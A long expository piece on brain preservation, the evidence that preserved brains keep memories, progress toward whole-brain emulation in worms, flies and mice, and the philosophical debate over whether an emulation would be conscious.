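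The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth set up a $100,000 prize for preserving a whole mammal brain so that its connectome would probably last a century. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes how he judged the pig brain that won the final award in 2018. He watched it come out of cold storage, looked for ice damage as technicians cut it up, and took slices to examine himself. An electron microscope produced three-dimensional images of a randomly chosen spot in each of four slices. The synapses looked well preserved, and it appeared that an observer could trace the neurons' branches from one image to the next. The worst flaw was abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

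Song, in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, cites this as evidence that the method can keep every synapse intact. The images cover too little of the brain to show that. Together, the largest image from each of the four spots covers less than a billionth of a pig's brain. If a tenth of the brain had been damaged, four random spots would have missed the damage about two times in three. But Hayworth also inspected the brain by eye and imaged several other regions, with similar results, so widespread damage is unlikely.

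The prize-winning procedure has to begin before death, which the law does not allow for people. Song founded the company Nectome and spent nine years adapting the procedure to begin after death. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports that in pigs, cell membranes and synapses survived in fine detail and the samples were traceable when the team began washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Preservation failed when they began at about 18 minutes.

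The limit is so tight because the brain's blood vessels become blocked. Harms explains in *Nectome*, an account of a visit to the company, that without oxygen the cells lining the smallest vessels swell and clots form. Fluid then cannot reach much of the tissue, even if the neurons there are still in good condition. Song works to a stricter limit of 12 minutes and has completed the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes.

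Nectome's team expects the preserved brains to stay stable for thousands of years, according to the study's abstract, which is reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. They propose storing the brains at about −35°C, where they calculate that key molecules would degrade by 0.1% in 6,000 years. Song has tested durability more directly by leaving half of a fixed rat brain in an oven at 60°C overnight. After choosing slices at random and consulting several neuroscientists, an outside investor concluded that the heated half was almost as well preserved as the cold half. This is good evidence that the tissue can survive a power cut, but the 6,000-year figure is an extrapolation from chemistry.

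### Vitrified brains that shrink

Many people in cryonics would rather not fix the brain with chemicals, because doctors might one day be able to warm an unfixed brain and restart it. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) vitrified mouse brains and then briefly restored function in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Nobody has yet revived a whole mammal after vitrification.

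Cryoprotectant enters the brain more slowly than water leaves it, so the brain shrinks. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* examines a 2026 paper in which Fahy's team at 21st Century Medicine studied this problem. Their cryoprotectant solution, M22, draws water out strongly because its osmotic concentration is about 100 times that of blood plasma. A brain full of it can lose half its weight. Synapses are still visible under the microscope, but the tissue is too compressed for anyone to follow a neuron's branches.

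Fahy's team diluted the M22 in rabbit brains before examining them. Partial dilution gave neurons a more normal shape, though it was still hard to tell where some branches ended and others began. Further dilution let water rush back in and burst some cells. The team reports that it has since prevented the bursting, even after washing out all the M22, but it has not published the data.

They also examined samples from a 73-year-old man who had died of cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before death, and the M22 went in three hours after he died. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples showed no obvious ice damage, and cells regained their general shape when the team partly rehydrated them. But the team viewed the rehydrated samples only through a light microscope, which cannot show whether the connections survived. Vitrification may preserve the connectome, but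 the evidence for aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation is much better.

### Whether anyone has been preserved this way

Nobody appears to have received Nectome's new procedure yet. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reported in May that the company was preparing to offer it to terminally ill people, and no human case has become public since.

Song has preserved donated human brains after longer delays. The best-preserved one came from a 46-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. She reached him about 90 minutes after his assisted death. Some regions of his brain took up no fluid, and Hayworth judged that even a region that had taken it up well was not traceable. Song had once hoped to work with hospices, where deaths are not scheduled, but results like this persuaded her that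 the death must be planned.

Nectome relies legally on both assisted dying and body donation. Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to people with less than six months to live, who must take the drugs themselves. Nectome can begin preservation only after the patient is declared dead. Clients would donate their brain and body for research, according to a magazine article by the company's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, reproduced in *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026). In the discussion of *Less Dead*, Song says the company operates only in Oregon for now and sells places in advance. No regulator has approved brain preservation as a medical treatment.

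A planned death only partly solves the problem of timing. Harms notes that patients can take hours to die after swallowing the drugs, and nobody is sure how much this damages the brain. People with dementia would face an especially hard choice, because by the time they had six months left to live, the disease might have destroyed much of what they wanted to keep.

In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to end one's life with help, whether or not one is ill. German, Grotemeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, describe a woman in her early fifties with ALS who arranged an assisted suicide and asked their hospital to preserve her brain. She gave written consent under a protocol that an ethics board had approved. But German law treats an assisted death as unnatural, so the authorities had to release her body before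 pathologists could remove the brain, 20 hours after she died.

The doctors soaked her brain in fixative for two weeks, since pumping was no longer practical, and then moved it into a vitrification solution for storage at −150°C. This was not the procedure that had worked in pigs. A sample had some intact synapses, but the tissue was full of holes. German and colleagues propose a hospital unit where death, organ donation and preservation would follow one another without delay. That would require new laws, and they acknowledge that it might tempt vulnerable people to die sooner.

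Preservation is also extremely rare. Harms, who has bought two places with Nectome and wants it to succeed, estimates that fewer than 50 people a year enter cryonic storage worldwide, and that most are preserved more than a day after death. With so few people preserved, preservation could not yet justify delaying superintelligence for long for the sake of people now alive. Harms thinks perhaps three-quarters of Americans could in theory qualify for an assisted death, so the main obstacles to wider use may be cost, custom and trust.

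### What a still brain may leave out

A perfectly preserved brain captures a person's mind at only one moment, but there is some evidence that this could be enough to store it. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and a few avalanche victims have survived long periods without blood flow to the brain. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the field, notes that such people can recover with their memories and personality largely intact. Long-term memories must therefore depend on something that lasts when electrical activity stops, such as the pattern and strength of the brain's synapses. Whatever a person was thinking about just before death is probably lost.

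A little evidence also comes from cold storage. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, tiny worms still showed a learned behaviour after researchers cryopreserved and revived them. But these worms have only about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a person, and no independent group has repeated the experiment.

In all these cases the original brain started working again, so nobody had to extract information from it. A chilled patient keeps every molecule, including any that a scan would miss or that fixation would alter. Memories might depend partly on which receptors sit at each synapse, or on the channels that determine how readily a neuron fires. Aldehydes should hold most of these molecules in place, but they wipe out the electrical and chemical differences across cell membranes. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome the 100 Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018)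 reported that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its connection with Nectome, it said neuroscientists did not yet know whether any method keeps all the molecules that memory needs. They still don't know. A convincing test would be to train an animal, preserve its brain and work out from the structure alone what it had learned.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories and whether a preserved brain could retain them. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, but respondents disagreed on how detailed a scan would need to be. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that an ideally preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, with answers clustered near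 75% and near 10%.

The median respondent gave almost the same chance, 40%, that such a brain could yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. This is odd, because an emulation would need far more information than a single decoded memory. Respondents may have thought that a snapshot captures either nearly everything or nearly nothing, or they may have answered loosely. The median estimate rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the brain's activity during life, so people who hope to be emulated may have reason to want such recordings. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125. Fewer than one in ten of the invited neuroscientists replied, and those who did may not be typical.

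### What people in the field expect

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to 22 people who work on preserving brains or bodies. It asked them to imagine that someone already signed up for preservation, usually the respondent, died within a month, and to estimate the chance that each of 11 problems would by itself prevent revival. The average estimates included 38% for preservation being inadequate even in ideal conditions, 36% for dying too far from a provider, 35% for a badly performed procedure, 33% for the storage organisation failing and 32% for human extinction.

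McKenzie and colleagues warn against multiplying these figures, because the problems are related. The chance of escaping all 11 would be about 2% if they were independent and 62% if they always occurred together. The range is too wide to help anyone decide whether to sign up, but even the low end might attract someone who would otherwise certainly die.

The practitioners' 38% implies a 62% chance that ideal preservation keeps enough information. The neuroscientists' medians were about 40%, and German and colleagues cite a survey of American physicians with a median of 25.5%. The questions differed, but it is unsurprising that the practitioners are the most hopeful, since they chose to work in preservation and some of them earn their living from it.

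On average, the practitioners gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The averages were 53% for rebuilding the brain molecule by molecule and 23% for repairing its cells with tiny robots. Most expected emulation to come first.

The 22 respondents disagreed about whether an emulation would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would, and three more leaned that way. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not, one leaned against it and one was unsure. The answer affects what a person should hope for more than how they should be preserved, because most respondents thought molecular repair, if it ever becomes possible, would probably work on both fixed and unfixed brains.

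## Can a brain be run on a computer?

Emulating a preserved human brain is a distant goal, since nobody can yet emulate even a worm's brain in full. Zanichelli and colleagues consider three capabilities necessary: recording the activity of living brains, mapping the connectome, and building a model that behaves correctly. All three have advanced a great deal since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, but mostly in very small animals. The table shows how far each had come by September 2025.

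| Animal | Neurons | Individual neurons recorded at once | Connectome | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 150 | Complete, for several worms | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Over 70,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | About 3,000 neurons that control eye movements |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Many of those in the upper part of the brain | Complete | Over 127,000 simplified neurons |
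| Mouse | 70 million | Up to 1 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 230,000 neurons involved in vision |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Compared with a fly, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons and a person about 600,000 times as many. The human model in the last row is less of an achievement than it looks, because nobody has the data to make it resemble a real person's brain.

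### Recording living brains

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To make the largest recordings, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. The glow usually changes too slowly to show single spikes, and the film of a million mouse neurons had only two frames a second. Electrodes can detect every spike, but they record from a few thousand neurons at most.

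One team used a newer kind of glowing protein, which responds directly to voltage, to record between a quarter and a third of a young zebrafish's neurons 200 times a second, though it presented data from only one fish. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The worm's neurons are hard to follow because its body bends as it moves, and the fly's brain is full of air tubes that scatter light.

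Larger brains are much harder to record because light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has historically doubled about every five years. At that rate, it would take more than 80 years to go from a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain, although progress has recently been faster. Researchers cannot genetically alter people, and the best human recordings come from electrodes that surgeons insert for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible.

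### Mapping the wiring

Mapping is easier to scale up because dead tissue doesn't have to be imaged quickly. Technicians photograph slices tens of nanometres thick with an electron microscope, software traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes. The first worm connectome took 15 years of mostly manual work and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron.

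Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also harder to trace. Correcting the nearby branches of one large neuron from a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours. But an AI system called PATHFINDER recently made correction 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the whole process cost one cent per neuron, a human connectome would cost $860 million.

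Scanning may then become the main expense. At current speeds, about 30,000 electron microscopes would need ten years to scan a human brain. Technicians could instead use expansion microscopy, soaking the tissue in a gel that swells until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. This also lets them label particular proteins. In one demonstration, a team scanned a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to scan a human brain.

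Another light microscope collects data about 56 times faster, though not yet in enough detail to trace every neuron. If it could capture that detail at the same speed, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. At present prices they would cost roughly $3 to $4 billion, excluding wages and chemicals. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or about an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, but compression could reduce this more than a hundredfold. Mapping a human connectome would therefore be a huge industrial project, but it would not break any known physical limit.

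### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Biologists have had a map of the 300 neurons in the worm C. elegans since 1986, but nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does. Such a map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Suppose a map shows ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B, and B fires when its voltage rises by 15 millivolts. If each synapse adds two millivolts, A can make B fire on its own. If each adds one, A needs help from other neurons. If the synapses are inhibitory, A makes B less likely to fire.

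Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but reveal little about their receptors and channels. The size of a synapse is some guide to its strength, since in one part of the mouse cortex larger synapses are reliably stronger. But neurons also release chemicals that influence cells they do not touch. Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring.

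Experiments like this one supply much of the missing information, because they show what each neuron causes and not just which neurons are active together. A fly's neurons form almost 20 billion pairs, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse, so researchers could test just those, which would take roughly 2 million tests. However, the worm results give reason to doubt that this shortcut is safe.

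Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules that connect structure to behaviour in small animals, where researchers can record, disturb and map the same brain. Researchers could then apply the rules to a human connectome with chemical labels. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows how well the rules would carry over to humans. Many worm neurons, for example, signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes.

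A person also keeps learning, so an emulation would need rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over hours and years. These rules are especially hard to discover because the most detailed scans destroy the tissue, so researchers can look at each synapse only once. Without them, an emulation might respond normally for a short time but could not form new lasting memories.

### What the best models do

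The most complete worm model, BAAIWorm, connects 136 simulated neurons to a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does. Its makers adjusted its synapses until the simulated neural activity matched recordings. Other researchers trained AI models on recordings from 284 worms instead of simulating the biology. These models can predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

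In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain from its connectome and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases. They gave every synapse the same basic strength and adjusted that one number until sugar-sensing neurons had the right effect on a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. When 164 of the model's predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, were compared with experiments, 91% were correct. This is strong evidence that wiring contains a lot of information about simple behaviour. However, the simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and the tests focused on circuits that biologists already understood well.

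Lu and colleagues ran a human-scale simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. They estimated the wiring from medical scans that show only bundles of fibres. The simulation included 48 trillion synapses, but the outer layer of the human brain alone has about 164 trillion. It ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one day would take more than two months.

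### How much computing power it would take

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much of the brain's detail must be simulated. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips that the company xAI built in 2024, could in theory perform 10²⁰. That is 100,000 times the lowest estimate and one ten-billionth of the highest.

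Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this down by assuming a moderately detailed model that divides each neuron into five parts. A fly brain would then fit on one modern chip and a mouse brain on a small cluster, while a human brain would need a cluster close to the size of Colossus. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could reduce the calculations about a hundredfold, but every synapse would still have to be stored in memory, which has improved far more slowly than processing speed. The estimates leave out long-term learning and the slower chemical signals.

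If this level of detail is enough, computing power is no longer the main obstacle to human emulation, but no foreseeable computer could do it if emulation requires simulating individual molecules.

### The fly that Eon Systems announced

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, beside a cloud of flickering dots that represented its brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation covered over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

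The brain was the model that Shiu and colleagues had already published, and the body came from an existing simulation called NeuroMechFly. (Shiu owns shares in Eon and is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors.) Eon's contribution was to connect the two. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay about the video, explains how the system worked:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar or dust, activates sensory neurons in the brain model.
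2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Eon's software reads a few neurons that the team picked by hand and turns their activity into commands such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses next.

The connectome therefore helped select the action but did not move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into steps. Eon's system left them out and used ready-made controllers for walking and grooming. The flickering dots came mostly from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

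The essay points out that a few simple rules could have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that such a capable body could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The foundation promotes brain emulation research, so its criticism does not come from hostility to the goal.

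Eon had admitted most of this in a technical post, writing that the work did not prove structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg also told The Verge that uploading comes in different levels. But if any model based on real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model already qualified two years earlier. The demonstration was useful engineering, but it added almost nothing to the evidence that a connectome can be turned into a working animal.

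### How to tell whether an emulation works

An obvious check on Eon's fly would be to scramble the connectome and run the simulation again. If the fly still walked, groomed and ate at the right times, the wiring could not have been responsible for this behavior.

Passing that check would not be enough, because an emulation also has to produce behaviour in the same way the brain does. The Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, including in the circuit that works as the fly's compass. One existing test, ZAPBench, uses recordings of over 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish. A program is given ten seconds of activity and has to predict the next 30. Programs still do poorly at the longer predictions, and one that did well might only have learned common patterns. Researchers could detect this by silencing the same neuron in the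 animal and in the model, then checking whether both change in the same way.

Uploading also requires the model to match one particular animal. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as whether they prefer to turn left or right. Researchers could scan several flies of each kind. If each emulation kept its own fly's habit without anyone programming it in, that would be much better evidence of uploading than a realistic video. A person would be far harder to test, because friends and family could check only a small part of what the original remembered.

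### When it might happen

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported that scientists expected full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains in three to eight years, and of the human brain in a few decades. Anton Arkhipov, who works there, co-wrote Zanichelli's review, so the forecast and the review are not independent. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that much of the fly neuroscience community thought uploading a fly was probably decades away. The two forecasts may be partly about different goals, since a model of a typical fly brain is easier to build than a copy of a particular fly that can do everything the original did.

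Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that human emulation could be possible before the middle of the century if modelling neurons' electrical behaviour was enough. "A few decades" from 2026 is about the same date or slightly later, so the field is roughly on their schedule. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed gave a much later median estimate of about 2125.

All of these dates depend on funding and on progress in AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. If AGI arrives within the next decade, it will almost certainly come before human brain emulation, and superintelligence may well do so too.

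Superintelligence could then trace neurons almost without error, design better experiments and perhaps find the rules of learning in existing data. It would still have to wait for neurons to grow, for factories to build thousands of microscopes, and for animal tests to show that the scans had captured everything important. A careful programme would probably need at least a year or two, and longer if it had to show that an emulated mouse's memory and character stayed normal throughout its life.

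### Whether the research is dangerous

Some people concerned about AI once hoped that brain emulation would come before advanced AI. An emulated person would begin with human values, so emulating a trustworthy volunteer might be a safer route to powerful digital minds than building a machine from scratch. This hope now looks weak because emulation would arrive too late, and a single emulation might occupy a computing cluster that could instead run a great many AI systems. Small errors in the simulated chemistry could also change the emulated person's character, as drugs and lack of sleep do in people.

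A more serious objection is that trying to build emulations could make AI more dangerous. Researchers will learn how parts of the brain work before they can emulate all of it, and AI companies could copy whatever makes those parts intelligent without copying what makes people humane. On this argument, a finished emulation might be very valuable, but most projects will be left unfinished and would do harm. It would be hard to keep the results secret in a programme that needed thousands of workers and many laboratories.

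Defenders of the research can answer that a connectome shows how neurons are connected but not how they learn, and that learning is what AI companies would most want to copy. This is a good defence of mapping, but not of the whole programme, because an emulated person who could not learn would not have much of a life. Filling the gaps with machine learning would not avoid the problem either, because it might produce a capable system whose thinking gradually became less human.

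The harm this could do depends on how much AI companies still have to learn from brains. AI has advanced very quickly while borrowing little from recent neuroscience, and a field of 500 people is tiny beside the AI industry, so emulation research at its present size probably adds little danger. The danger would be greater if governments or companies spent tens of billions of dollars to discover how the brain learns before anyone knew how to make advanced AI safe.

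People who hope to be uploaded have less reason to take that risk than it may seem. If their brains are well preserved, they can wait until superintelligence has arrived, when the research would be faster and could no longer hasten that arrival. Waiting is worse for those who will die without being preserved, but a rushed programme is unlikely to produce a human emulation in time for most of them.

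## Would an emulation be conscious?

An emulation could match its original in every test of memory and behaviour and still feel nothing. A universe full of such emulations would probably contain no well-being or suffering. Some philosophers think a being without experiences could still be better or worse off, perhaps depending on whether it gets what it wants. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that computers could have welfare without experiences.

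On Bostrom's figures, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ emulated people or 10²³ biological ones. Even if settlers see only a one-in-a-million chance that emulations are conscious, the expected number of conscious emulated people is 10³², a billion times the biological population. Anyone who maximised expected value on the total view would therefore fill every star system with computers, and the resulting universe would almost certainly contain no conscious people. Keeping 1% of the stars for biological people would guarantee 10²¹ conscious lives and give up only 1% of the possible gain. A person considering destructive uploading cannot hedge in this way. If the emulation is not conscious, the person has died, even if the emulation tells the family otherwise.

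### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness, so Chalmers (1995) argues indirectly. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on the other parts and on signals from outside. It leaves out what the parts are made of. Chalmers wants the description detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means describing it at the level of neurons.

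To test the principle, suppose it is false. Dave, the patient in Chalmers's uploading example, is watching a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd roaring and has a headache. Robot has exactly the same functional organisation as Dave but is made of silicon chips and has no qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. Surgeons could turn Dave into a copy of Robot by gradual uploading, replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron would.

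Dave was conscious at the start and Robot is not, so Dave's experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules within it, ended all his experience of colour and sound. Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature that contains such a jump.

If Dave's experience faded, then a patient somewhere in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink where Dave saw red and hears a distant rumble instead of a roar. But Joe's brain does everything that Dave's did, so Joe praises the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and believes what he is saying. He is awake, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience never faded and Robot was conscious.

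The American philosopher John Searle imagined a grimmer possibility, which Chalmers quotes. The patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game, so nothing in them could correspond to the new thought that he is going blind.

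The fading argument leaves open whether Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. To rule that out, Chalmers imagines replacing the brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these steps must change the experience noticeably. Surgeons give Dave a silicon copy of the part that makes the difference, along with a switch that puts either the copy or the original in control. As they flip the switch back and forth, the apple on his desk looks red to him, then blue, then red again. Dave is staring at the apple but notices no change, because his functional organisation is the same either way. Chalmers thinks this "dancing" is even harder to believe in than fading, though he later considered the fading argument stronger.

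### The premise a critic must reject

Both arguments rest on the premise that a rational, attentive person cannot be badly wrong about their own experience. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on neurons, then Joe's ability to inspect his own experience has broken down, and calling him healthy because his functional organisation is intact assumes that nothing else matters. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adds that people often fail to notice changes in what they see. But they usually miss things they were not attending to, whereas Dave is looking straight at the apple.

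Block's objection shows that the argument isn't a proof. Chalmers claims only that his opponents must accept something very strange.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid the strange result that Joe has a faded experience and is wrong about it. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and only a brain can have it. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that what produces it is still a brain, just as it becomes unclear whether a shrinking pile of sand is still a heap. At some stage it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that Joe sees vivid red. He certainly doesn't see pale pink, so he has no faded experience to be wrong about. There is also no single neuron whose replacement marks the point where his experience stops.

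This clever reply lets a biological theory survive the argument, but it means that for part of the operation there is no definite answer to whether Joe feels anything. Many people will find that as hard to believe as fading.

Other critics deny that a chip could do a neuron's job. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some of a neuron's spikes also seem to protect the cell from harmful chemicals. Chalmers can reply that his principle covers only systems with the same organisation, so it could be true even if silicon can't have that organisation. But then the principle may not apply to emulations.

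These facts are a bigger problem for replacing parts of a living brain with chips than for emulating a whole brain in software. A chip in a living brain has to sense real gas, while a program that models the whole brain can calculate where the gas goes, though this takes more computing. A real emulation would still fall short of the exact match Chalmers describes. The difference probably matters little, since the random noise in a brain varies from moment to moment without making anyone unconscious.

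### Simulated storms and simulated minds

Searle's main objection applies even to a perfect emulation. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to produce a mind than to expect a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. Simulating a process means calculating how it would unfold, not reproducing its causal powers, and he thought brains produce consciousness through those powers. In his famous example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions perfectly by following written rules, without understanding any of his answers. Searle also imagined the man opening and closing water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker's brain, and thought there would still be no understanding.

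Chalmers replies that simulation preserves some properties and loses others. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation. The comparison with rain therefore doesn't help until we know which kind of property consciousness is. The man in the room is only one component, and the understanding might belong to the whole system. It is odd that a building full of pipes could be in pain, but it is also odd that a kilogram or so of wet tissue can be, which nobody would have guessed from looking at it.

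*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends a version of Searle's view. It argues that two systems can run the same algorithm without undergoing the same physical process, and that consciousness requires the physical process. The first claim is plainly right, but Chalmers denies the second.

### Why the hardware might matter

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more exact reason to doubt that emulations would be conscious. The theory equates consciousness with integrated causal power, which is roughly how much the parts of a physical system affect one another's states as a single whole, beyond what they would do if the system were cut into separate pieces. A brain region whose neurons are densely connected in both directions scores highly. In a conventional computer, only a few other transistors affect each transistor at a time, so the machine divides easily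 into small, nearly independent pieces.

The score depends on the hardware, not the program. A computer would have the same very low level of consciousness whether it was running a perfect emulation of Dave or adding up a payroll. A machine with a separate physical component for every neuron, connected as the neurons were, might score about as highly as a brain.

The theory is therefore compatible with Chalmers's view for much of the operation. If each chip is a separate device with the old neuron's connections, Dave may stay conscious. The two views diverge when engineers move the work of billions of chips onto processors that update many simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers considers a similar case, in which tiny people each do the job of one neuron, then gradually take over one another's jobs until a single person does everything using written notes. He thinks the experience would survive.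 Tononi's supporters must say that it disappears while the reports continue as before. They accept this because they don't think consciousness depends on what a system does.

Supporters of integrated information theory have to accept that some useless objects are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would score higher than a human brain on the theory's measure of consciousness while doing nothing intelligent. Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, agreed that the grid would be conscious. Most people would take this as evidence that the theory is wrong. But its more general point, that a program's organisation may differ from that of the machine running it, doesn't depend on the exact formula.

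### Whether only living things are conscious

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He describes perception as the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the outside world, while others are about the body and serve to keep things like temperature and blood pressure within safe limits. On his account, emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like, and the regulation extends down to single cells, which, unlike computers, constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive. Seth suspects that the most basic experience is a formless feeling of being alive, on which all other experience builds.

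An emulation would have a simulated body, which could include a simulated metabolism. Seth would answer that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as a weather forecast gets nothing wet. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal depends on there being some level below which finer detail doesn't matter. Engineers design computers to have such a level, but nothing about evolution required brains to have one.

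*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates two claims that biological naturalists make. The weaker claim is that consciousness needs biology because nothing else can perform the necessary functions. A working emulation would be strong evidence against it. The stronger claim, which Seth also develops, is that performing those functions in the wrong material would not be enough for consciousness. No engineering success could refute this stronger claim.

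Seth makes a good case that staying alive shaped human consciousness, but this doesn't show that only living things can be conscious, just as the history of flight in birds doesn't show that aircraft need feathers. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Seth says that his arguments don't disprove machine consciousness, and that it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. An emulation would be organised much like a brain but made of very different material, so it is hard to say how far this concession applies to it.

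### The Copernican argument

Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and two philosophers want to do something similar for human biochemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), argue as follows:

- Over its lifetime, the observable universe contains at least 1,000 species capable of complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals.
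- These species are not all made of the same kinds of molecules.
- Some of those with different chemistry are conscious.

The figure of 1,000 is very cautious, because it amounts to one such species per billion galaxies, while scientists in one survey gave a median estimate of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. For the second premise, Pober and Schwitzgebel point out that life on Earth uses one set of 20 amino acids out of a vast number of possible sets. Life in clouds of sulphuric acid like those of Venus might also use much more silicon, although its long molecules would almost certainly still need a carbon backbone.

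The third premise depends on presuming that humans are not special. If only 2% of these species were conscious, humanity would be very lucky to be among them. If at least 20% were, there would be at least 200 conscious species, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all shared our chemistry. A sceptic can reply that only conscious beings ever ask whether they are conscious, so finding that we are isn't a matter of luck. Pober and Schwitzgebel treat the presumption as a default that evidence could overturn, and it seems reasonable as a default.

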